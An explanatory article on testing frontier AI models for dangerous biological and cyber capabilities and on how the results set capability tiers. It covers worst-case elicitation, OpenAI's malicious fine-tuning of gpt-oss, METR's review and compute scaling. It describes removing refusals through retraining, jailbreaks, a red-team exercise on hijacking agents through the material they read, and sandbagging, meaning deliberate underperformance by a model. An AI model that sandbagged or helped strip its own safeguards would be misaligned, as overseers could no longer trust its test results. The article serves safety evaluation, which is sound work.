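# Worst-case testing of dangerous AI capabilities and the assignment of capability tiers

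## What is a capability tier, and what does worst-case testing mean?

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before release and sort the models into *capability tiers* based on the results. Most of these abilities could help someone do harm on a large scale: making biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, or automating AI research itself. Each tier covers a range of dangerous ability and determines which *safeguards* a model needs, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, and security against theft. The boundary between tiers is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability. Developers publish their thresholds and the matching safeguards in a policy called a *safety framework*. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a High tier and a Critical tier. Governments also run tests, though the UK's AI Safety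 Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) says its tests are not "government safety certificates".

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking exercises on isolated practice machines. Given a plain prompt, the model solves 10 and refuses to help with many of the others. The developer then takes a version trained not to refuse, gives it a command line and a file for notes, and lets it work over many steps. That version solves 35. Finally, the developer trains it further on similar exercises with known solutions, and it solves 50. The developer's framework sets the threshold for a higher tier at 40 solved exercises, a cruder rule than any real framework uses. Which of the three scores should set the tier?

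There is a case for using each figure. Ten is roughly what an ordinary customer would see. An attacker who talks the model out of its refusals and writes some software around it might get close to 35. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen, anyone with the hardware and know-how can do the further training and could reach 50. That figure is what one team managed in the time it had, and it isn't a natural limit.

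*Worst-case elicitation* is testing that tries to measure the most dangerous performance a capable, determined attacker could get from a model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, advises evaluators who have several versions of a model or its surrounding software to use the highest-performing one. Under that advice, the invented model scores 50 and goes into the higher tier.

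### What the three scores measure

A *capability* is what a model can do, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. The score of 10 mixes the two, because a refusal and a failed attempt both count as an unsolved exercise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical definition that separates them, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it “tried”. On that definition, a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. Evaluators therefore often work with a *helpful-only model*, a version trained not to refuse, so that the remaining failures have more to do with skill.

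Tiers for misuse are based on capability because the attacker supplies the intention. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. The model's propensity to cause harm still matters when the developer decides whether it is safe to deploy, and that propensity needs separate tests.

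The “if it tried” definition works less well when tools are involved. A model that can only produce text cannot run a program, even if it gives good advice about programs. The software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in steps is its *scaffold*, and ability belongs to the model and scaffold together. Saying that a model “can't hack” is therefore incomplete without describing the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that without an account of how the testers got the performance, a capability claim is “really just a claim about a testing configuration”.

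After further training, often nobody can tell whether the last 15 points of a model's score came from skill it already had or from something new the developer taught it. For misuse, this matters less than it might seem, since an attacker who holds the weights could do the same training. It matters more if no plausible attacker could get the training material.

Getting a model to show its best performance on a task is called *capability elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's recorded test performance and the best performance obtainable from it. In the invented case, the gap is at least 40 points for the plain prompt and at least 15 for the helpful-only version with tools. The gap for the run that scored 50 is unknown, because a test result by itself gives only a lower bound on the best obtainable score.

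Risk assessment requires an upper bound on how badly a model could behave. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces such a bound for a given setting. The bound comes from comparing the real attacker with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. If the red team has more labour and skill, the attacker will probably not do better than it did. The essay's example compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with lone-wolf terrorists, which favours the contractors. The argument is much weaker against the whole community of people who tinker with openly released models, because their methods keep improving and no team can match all of them.

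"Worst case" always means the worst case given a particular attacker. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends building tests around a specific adversary, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power or data for much further training, rather than one with unlimited resources. Developers have begun to write this into policy, though loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that ties elicitation effort to the resources of the actors the developer is worried about, but faults it for not specifying those resources.

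### Three kinds of test

Automated tests give a model a fixed set of questions or exercises and score the results, usually with a program. The 100 hacking exercises are an example. Developers can easily repeat automated tests on every version of a model and compare the scores. The AI Safety Institute describes these tests as potentially “broad but shallow” and uses them to decide what to investigate further. A high score is decent evidence that the model can do tasks like those in the set, but it doesn't measure how much a person would gain from the model's help.

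In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional penetration testers probe the model as an attacker might, changing approach when one fails and following up on partly correct answers. They can find things that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set, and they can tell a plausible-sounding plan from one that would work. The result depends on who the experts were and how long they had, so it is hard to repeat. Red-teaming can test either capabilities or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum separates "maximal capability" evaluations, which testers run before safeguards are added, from safeguard evaluations, which they run afterwards. If a red team can't get past a model's refusals, the test gives some information about the refusals but little about the model's underlying capability.

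Trials with human participants measure *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a task compared with working without it. One group gets the model, a control group gets only other resources such as web search, and both attempt a task such as the steps of a laboratory protocol. Some trials happen entirely at a computer, and others, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its guide to biological testing, take place in a real laboratory. Many thresholds describe help to a person, and trials come closest to measuring that help. But trials are slow, and the participants are volunteers rather than attackers.

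The tools available to the comparison group can also change, since a person using today's search engines may already be getting AI-written answers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of published frameworks, reports that OpenAI defines one of its biological thresholds relative to the tools available in 2021. That avoids the problem in the definition but makes the right control group harder to arrange.

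Developers rarely run every test on every model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes testing that escalates in stages. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe, automated tests may be enough. If it doesn't, the developer can test the model on particular skills that experts think attackers lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique. If none of these skills remains a bottleneck, the developer simulates a large part of the attack, with and without the model. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may run a human trial early to find out whether a supposed bottleneck is real.

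### From threat model to safeguard

Six steps lead from a worry about criminals to a decision about safeguards, and an error can enter at any of them.

1. The *threat model* is an account of who causes the harm, by what route, and what stands in their way now. For the invented model, take a small criminal group with no specialist that wants to break into hospital networks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, compares the attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A model adds rungs, and the same model may bring one group within reach of its target and leave another far below. The developer may pick the wrong group, or miss a route altogether.

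2. The threshold turns the threat model into a described ability, here perhaps “can break into a defended organisation from start to finish without expert help”. Real thresholds lean on adverbs. One of Anthropic's, in the version of its policy that METR surveyed in 2025, concerned the ability to “significantly help” people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Two careful readers could disagree about “significantly”. The line may also sit beyond the point at which serious harm begins.

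3. A *proxy task* is a safe, measurable task that replaces the harmful one, because nobody can let a model loose on a real hospital. The 100 exercises are the proxy. If the practice machines have no defenders watching them, the exercises are easier than the real thing and overstate the danger. If the model has to work alone where a real criminal would step in and unstick it, they understate it.

4. The score is where elicitation comes in. Weak prompting, leftover refusals or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance by the model) push it down, while exercises that leaked into the training data push it up. METR asks evaluators to sort failures into “spurious” ones, which have an easy fix, and “real” ones, which have no obvious fix. An agent that stalls on a badly formatted command belongs with the spurious failures, and counting it as proof of inability would be a mistake.

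5. Placing the model in a tier requires a step back from the proxy to the harm, which Redwood Research calls extrapolation. Fifty exercises out of 100 is not yet a statement about hospitals. Somebody has to judge what it implies, and every number can be right while the inference is wrong.

6. The safeguards may be too weak for the tier, or the developer may have designed them for a model that has since changed. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that developers keep training models and connecting them to new tools after release, and recommended fresh evaluation before any update that could raise the risk.

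Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while an easy proxy makes it look more dangerous. These errors can offset each other, so a developer may assign the right tier by accident and never notice. More thorough elicitation fixes only the first error. Raising the invented model's score from 50 to 60 doesn't help much if the exercises have little to do with how criminals get into hospitals.

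### How the practice began

These terms are only a few years old. Early in 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and keep themselves running before the models were released more widely. That May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits proposed making such testing routine. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to political strategy, and wanted the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. They also asked evaluators to draw out latent abilities through prompting or further training, which is most of what worst-case elicitation involves. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Two months later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed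 to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks by the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three existing frameworks and found that each centred on capability thresholds. Law and official guidance have since adopted the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, but only seven included a commitment to test in a way that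 does not underestimate what the model can do.

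## How do evaluators search for the most a model can do?

A developer that promises not to underestimate its model has taken on a search problem. Imagine every method that a particular attacker could feasibly use on the model, including every prompt, tool, scaffold and training run within that attacker's means, and call this set *E*. Each method *e* gives some average score *s(e)* on a set of tasks. For that attacker, the model's true capability is the highest of these scores:

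*C* = max *s(e)*, over all *e* in *E*

Evaluators only have time for a smaller set of methods, *T*, and they report the highest score within it:

*R* = max *s(e)*, over all *e* in *T*

If the attacker could use everything in *T*, then *R* cannot exceed *C*, and the elicitation gap is *C* − *R*. For the invented hacking model, *T* contained three methods and *R* was 50. Adding a fourth method could only raise *R* or leave it unchanged.

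Nobody can list *E* in full. Ten prompts, five scaffolds and four training recipes already combine into 200 versions of the test, and the best prompt for the original model may not be the best one after retraining. People also keep inventing methods, so *C* can rise after release even though the weights stay the same. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty.

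### From prompts to retraining

Changing the prompt requires only chat access to the model. Evaluators reword the task to remove ambiguity, ask the model to plan or to break the problem into parts, and have it reason more before answering. They can write the variations by hand or have a language model propose them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt that works badly on a model shows little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Evaluators also need to know who is running the model. Two companies may serve the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with different memory limits or with compressed weights, which can change its abilities.

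Evaluators usually have to deal with refusals early. An outsider can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. A developer can supply a helpful-only version, which is meant to comply with every request, and anyone who has the weights can make one. Even experienced testers run into refusals. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI staff found both refusals and faults in tool use when they reviewed 6,390 transcripts of their own automated tests. By contrast, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

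METR's minimum for tools and scaffolds is room for the model to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can read, and some way to handle tasks too long for its working memory. More elaborate scaffolds split a job among several copies of the model or have the copies criticise each other's work. Evaluators can do all of this without access to the model's weights, but it takes engineering time, and they can mistake a bug in the scaffold for a lack of ability.

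Evaluators can also generate several outputs and keep the best, if they have some way to recognise it. In hacking, they can run each exploit and keep one that works. Answers to a biology question can't be tested without laboratory work, so evaluators may choose the most common answer or ask the model to judge them. Neither method helps much if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate worked examples of success. It requires good examples and either access to the model's weights or a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This can take a model beyond anything in a set of demonstrations, but it needs a reliable grader, a lot of computing power, and tasks on which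 the model succeeds at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no successful behaviour to reinforce.

### Tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another

When an evaluator tries many methods and reports the best score, that score tends to overstate how well the method works, because each measured score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 25 exercises, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each exercise whichever prompt it gets. Every prompt's true score is 50%, but the best of the 20 measured scores will average about 69%. If the evaluator reruns that prompt on fresh exercises, the score will fall back to around 50%.

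Fine-tuning increases the risk of overfitting, since a model can memorise solutions to the tasks it trained on. So evaluators choose their methods on one set of tasks and score the chosen method on another. NAAIMES calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests a three-way split. Evaluators use two to five tasks for exploration, trying things by hand and reading what the model does. They use another 70–80% of the tasks for tuning. The last 20–30% produce the reported score, and evaluators shouldn't look at them until they have finished tuning.

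The split leaves fewer exercises for the final score, which makes that score less precise. A hundred exercises might yield 24 for the final score, and a result near 50% would then have a standard error of about ten percentage points. The split percentages are only rules of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

A red-teaming exercise by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, illustrates what a disciplined search can find. It tested attacks that hijack an AI agent through the material it reads, so it measured a weakness in the model rather than a dangerous skill. CAISI and AISI staff developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks, then scored them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Overfitting can't explain the jump, because the new attack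 hadn't been tuned on the held-back tasks.

AISI's protocol sets out this sort of discipline as a checklist. With the invented hacking model, evaluators might first record a baseline, such as the helpful-only version's score of 35 with a command line, so that they can tell whether later changes helped. They would then choose a type of analysis, since comparing two scaffolds requires a different design from seeking the highest possible score. Next, they would run a small pilot, which should expose a broken tool or a misleading instruction before the full run.

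After the pilot, evaluators turn to what AISI regards as the craft side of elicitation. They fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might still improve the score. If they train the model, they keep the test exercises out of the training data and account for differences between the two sets. Finally, they report the results in a shared format, including the methods that had no effect, so that colleagues don't waste time on them again.

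AISI says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another, and it treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still evolving. The checklist makes two teams' searches easier to compare, but following it doesn't show that either has found the most a model can do.

Evaluators still have to decide when to stop. Under METR's guidelines, they tune until they have dealt with every "spurious" failure (one with an easy, general fix) and every other major type of failure, or at least the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. METR also recognises "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may hurt performance on others, such as telling an agent with a limited budget to check its work more carefully. In the final scoring, evaluators may still repair spurious failures, but not real ones, and rerun the task. This gives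 them some discretion, so METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks is a sign of overfitting. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these guidelines when it published them in 2024, and it described them as informed guesses.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of such a search concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model themselves, which they called *malicious fine-tuning*, and measured what the retrained model could do. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which doesn't account for users retraining the model.

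OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The imagined attacker could not train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement-learning methods as a stand-in for the attacker's, reasoning that few attackers would have better ones.

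The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, using a short extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0%, and with modest tuning, scores on general benchmarks held up. Outsiders had already published "uncensored" versions of other open-weight models, so there was no reason to expect this model's refusals to last.

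For biology, the team trained gpt-oss on specialist question sets and trained it to search the web while it reasoned. In early tests, the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore had o3, an earlier and more capable OpenAI model, insert errors into published protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The training raised scores substantially on many of the biology tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra practice. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not raise scores further.

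Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Both are among the easier things for an attacker to copy, although OpenAI trained the model specifically to browse well. Someone with much less than a seven-figure budget could plausibly get a good part of the gain.

It is less clear how much an attacker could recover by adding biological knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The team took this as a hint that restoring the data wouldn't be a quick way for attackers to improve the model, but also listed restoring it as a possible source of further gains. Filtering may also remove less than it appears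 to. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a biology model whose developers had excluded some hazardous data. Without any retraining of Evo 2, a simple statistical model used its internal activity to predict properties such as virulence about as well as a comparison model without the filtering.

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final score. NAAIMES also recommends separating tuning from scoring.

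The training barely helped, raising scores on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The team also tried five *cyber ranges*, small simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on them. When every model scores zero, a test can show that they all lack some skill it requires, but not which model is closest to having it.

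For the hacking challenges, the team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose among them. None of the added methods improved results by more than four percentage points. The team treated repeated attempts separately, as a question of scale, and estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge.

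The two methods that had worked in biology were of little use for hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. After training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures weren't specific to hacking. It mismanaged its time, misused tools, ignored hints, or dropped promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so a modest amount of extra practice on hacking puzzles couldn't be expected to fix these problems.

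That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the failures reflect a limit of the model. METR's guidelines count several similar problems, such as giving up with plenty of budget left or not knowing how the tools work, as spurious failures that a better scaffold or prompt should fix. The failures here persisted through a round of reinforcement learning, which suggests that they are harder to fix than METR's guidelines imply. But OpenAI's scaffolds were basic, and the company acknowledges that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere.

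OpenAI's case for release depended partly on a comparison with o3, which it had placed below its High tier in both biology and cyber. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on every cyber test except the ranges where both scored zero. If o3 is below High and the retrained model is no better than o3, the retrained model is probably below High too. This conclusion depends on OpenAI having placed o3 correctly, and in biology o3 was already close to the High threshold.

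The other part of the case was that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. To test this, OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best in biology, but by small margins on most tests. OpenAI did not give the other three models the same training, and says its results therefore underestimate what they could do at worst. If anything, this exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. It also means that nobody measured how dangerous the existing open-weight models could become.

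The researchers give several reasons why their tests may not have found the most that gpt-oss itself can do. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Many of the test scores had margins of error of several points. They also warn against relying only on marginal comparisons, since a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually bring open-weight models into the High or Critical tier.

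### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and others outside the company to review the method before release. METR received a description of the training data, transcripts of the tests, and an early draft of the paper, which reported results on o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions about catastrophic risk that would improve the elicitation or add evaluations and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out.

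METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, and neither organisation explains the difference. Four of the urgent recommendations were about elicitation, and METR considers that OpenAI met all four:

- train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols;
- show how scores change with more computing at test time;
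- spell out the assumed attacker's computing, expertise and data;
- separate refusals from lack of ability.

METR cared about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model that passed it might well have been placed in the High tier. OpenAI included made-up protocol errors in its training data in response to a request from METR, so the review changed the experiment as well as the write-up. However, METR was fairly generous in its scoring. It had asked for plots of test-time compute in both biology and cyber, and it counted the request as met after noting that OpenAI had supplied them for one evaluation. It marked an urgent request for clear High-tier criteria as only partly addressed.

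METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its public account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Readers can see what METR recommended, but they can't independently check how the paper changed in response.

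The review also exposed a gap in OpenAI's threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining of gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who used those weights would not need a seven-figure budget, because the start-up would already have done the retraining.

### What a small budget buys

At the other end of the scale, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could do with eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The team, mostly at Princeton University, used an openly available coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and gave it no help from people, outside information or a stronger model. It could improve only by using its own attempts at hacking tasks and the tasks' signal of whether an attempt had succeeded.

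They tested five ways to spend the money:

- let the agent try each task again from the start;
- let it take more steps within one attempt;
- have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions;
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts;
- have the model redesign the scaffold around it.

The main comparison used puzzles from a competition for high-school students, with 54 for development and 36 for testing. The basic agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

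Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best, ahead of plain repetition. It needs one extra call to the model per attempt, and someone with no particular hacking skill could set it up. Wallace and colleagues don't list it among their additional cyber methods, which shows how a resource-intensive search can still omit a low-compute method from *T*.

Fine-tuning on only 33 successes also helped. Longer training on the same examples made the agent more likely to repeat itself, so it gained less from extra attempts. The redesigned scaffolds improved on the original overall, but their scores varied a lot between rounds.

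The Princeton experiment produced a 23-point gain for under $36, while OpenAI's methods, backed by a far larger budget, produced four points. Several differences between the experiments may help explain the gap. The Princeton model was tested on high-school puzzles that were partly within its reach, so it had many near misses that could be turned into successes, while OpenAI tested its model on professional challenges. OpenAI's model had also had far more training as an agent before the experiment, so it may have had fewer easy gains left. The Princeton figure also compares one attempt by the basic agent with several attempts by the improved one.

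How much those extra attempts help depends on the target. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws can fail in private as often as necessary. On a live system, repeated failures may lock the account or alert the defenders, so the attacker has to make improvements in advance. Wei and colleagues found that gains within a small budget came mainly from methods that need repeated tries, so their result is strong evidence about offline work but weaker evidence about break-ins to live systems.

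### Newer open-weight models

OpenAI's results describe a model from 2025, and no one seems to have publicly repeated the experiment on a newer open-weight model yet. A repeat would now start from a more capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

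GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, offers some indirect evidence about the effect of further training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, then held back the weights for safety testing because the new model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

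So the small effect of cyber training on gpt-oss may not carry over to other models and training programmes. Z.ai is the model's own developer and probably had more data and expertise than the attacker OpenAI imagined, so its success doesn't show that a criminal group could have done the same. But if Z.ai publishes the improved weights, a criminal group can download them and will need only the hardware to run the model. *E* will then include everything that Z.ai's training achieved.

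## How much do computing budget and repeated attempts change the result?

An attacker can also get better results from a model by paying for more computing, without changing the prompt, the scaffold or the weights. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually give each attempt a *token budget*, a cap on how many tokens the model may process. The helpful-only version of the invented hacking model solved 35 of 100 exercises with tools. If doubling the token budget lets it solve five more, it reaches 40, the threshold for the higher tier.

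A model can use the extra tokens in two ways. In *serial* scaling, it works longer on a single attempt, so it can explore, notice mistakes and back out of dead ends. In *parallel* scaling, it makes many separate attempts from scratch, and somebody keeps one that worked. Because the score depends on the amount of computing in both cases, AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats ability as a *capability curve*, a plot of the score against the computing used. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the same model could do with more computing.

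The left end of a curve also shows roughly what an attacker with little money could get, and the right end is closer to what a well-funded group could get. Readers of published results often can't tell where on the curve a score lies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI technical paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), checked 61 sources that report test results and found that 42 gave no token limit.

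### Many separate attempts

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Over a whole test set, pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with only a 2% chance of solving each task per attempt would solve about 87% of the tasks if it had 100 attempts at each.

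But the average can also be 2% when *p* varies across tasks. Suppose *p* is 4% on half the tasks and zero on the other half. The single-attempt score is still 2%, but 100 attempts per task would solve about 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. More attempts can't raise that above 50%. So evaluators can't work out pass@100 from an average score. They need to know how the success rate varies across tasks, which is hard to learn from a few attempts at each. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, and a model that can't solve the task would produce the same result.

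Attempts by the same model are also rarely independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking set. They fitted a modified formula to the scores they had:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the formula for independent attempts. When α is smaller, each extra attempt counts for less. With an α of 0.5, for example, 100 attempts count as ten independent ones, so a 2% chance of success per attempt gives an 18% chance of at least one success instead of 87%.

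The figure of 367 is a rough extrapolation, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. Their formula always reaches 100% if *k* is large enough, which is only right if the model can eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve a third of them, it will never reach 75%. The estimate could also be too high, since an attacker doesn't have to keep repeating the same attempt. In the Princeton experiment, having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure worked better than plain repetition.

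Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group may be able to make hundreds of attempts offline, but that this is much less feasible on a live system. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt on a live system has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, an attacker who keeps trying until they get in or are shut out will succeed only about 17% of the time. With 100 independent attempts offline, the attacker would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

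Repeated attempts also cost money. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 2% chance of success, a success costs $500 on average. That is cheap for a useful exploit, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

### One long attempt

Hacking tests provide the clearest evidence that longer attempts matter. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, which were 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. The 50 million tokens include everything the model rereads at each step as well as the new text it writes. To keep such long attempts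 within the model's working memory, AISI used *compaction*, which condenses the earlier part of the work.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a hypothetical model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million could cross a capability threshold. That is a little over five points per doubling, and at that rate the next five points would require about 100 million tokens. AISI's samples were large enough to show that the budget affects success rates but too small to estimate those rates precisely.

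Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the smooth curve task by task. When a model solves a given task, it tends to need a similar number of tokens each time, at least on a logarithmic scale. Its chance of success on that task therefore stays low until the budget approaches that number, then climbs steeply. Because different tasks need different numbers of tokens, the average over many tasks rises steadily. This also explains why several short attempts aren't equivalent to one long one. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million each will nearly all fail, while a single attempt with all 50 million will probably succeed.

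McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks in each. Every model attempted each task ten times. Five attempts included feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct (or, on the medical test, how many points it earned), and the other five did not. The team also reanalysed AISI's results on two cyber tests.

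The table gives results for the five benchmarks, averaged across models. The gain is the improvement from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tried. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter attempts with the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Gain in points | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in ten shorter attempts |
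|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

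The gains on the two software benchmarks look small compared with those in AISI's shorter post, which reports that performance on the same benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The figures differ mainly because they have different starting points. Some public tests of these benchmarks already allow more than 7 million tokens, so they capture most of the gain that a test stopping at 1 million would miss. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems.

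On average, splitting the budget into ten attempts helped on every benchmark, but not at every budget. It began to help at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, it helped only near the maximum budget, once each short attempt had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* found a limit in the other direction.

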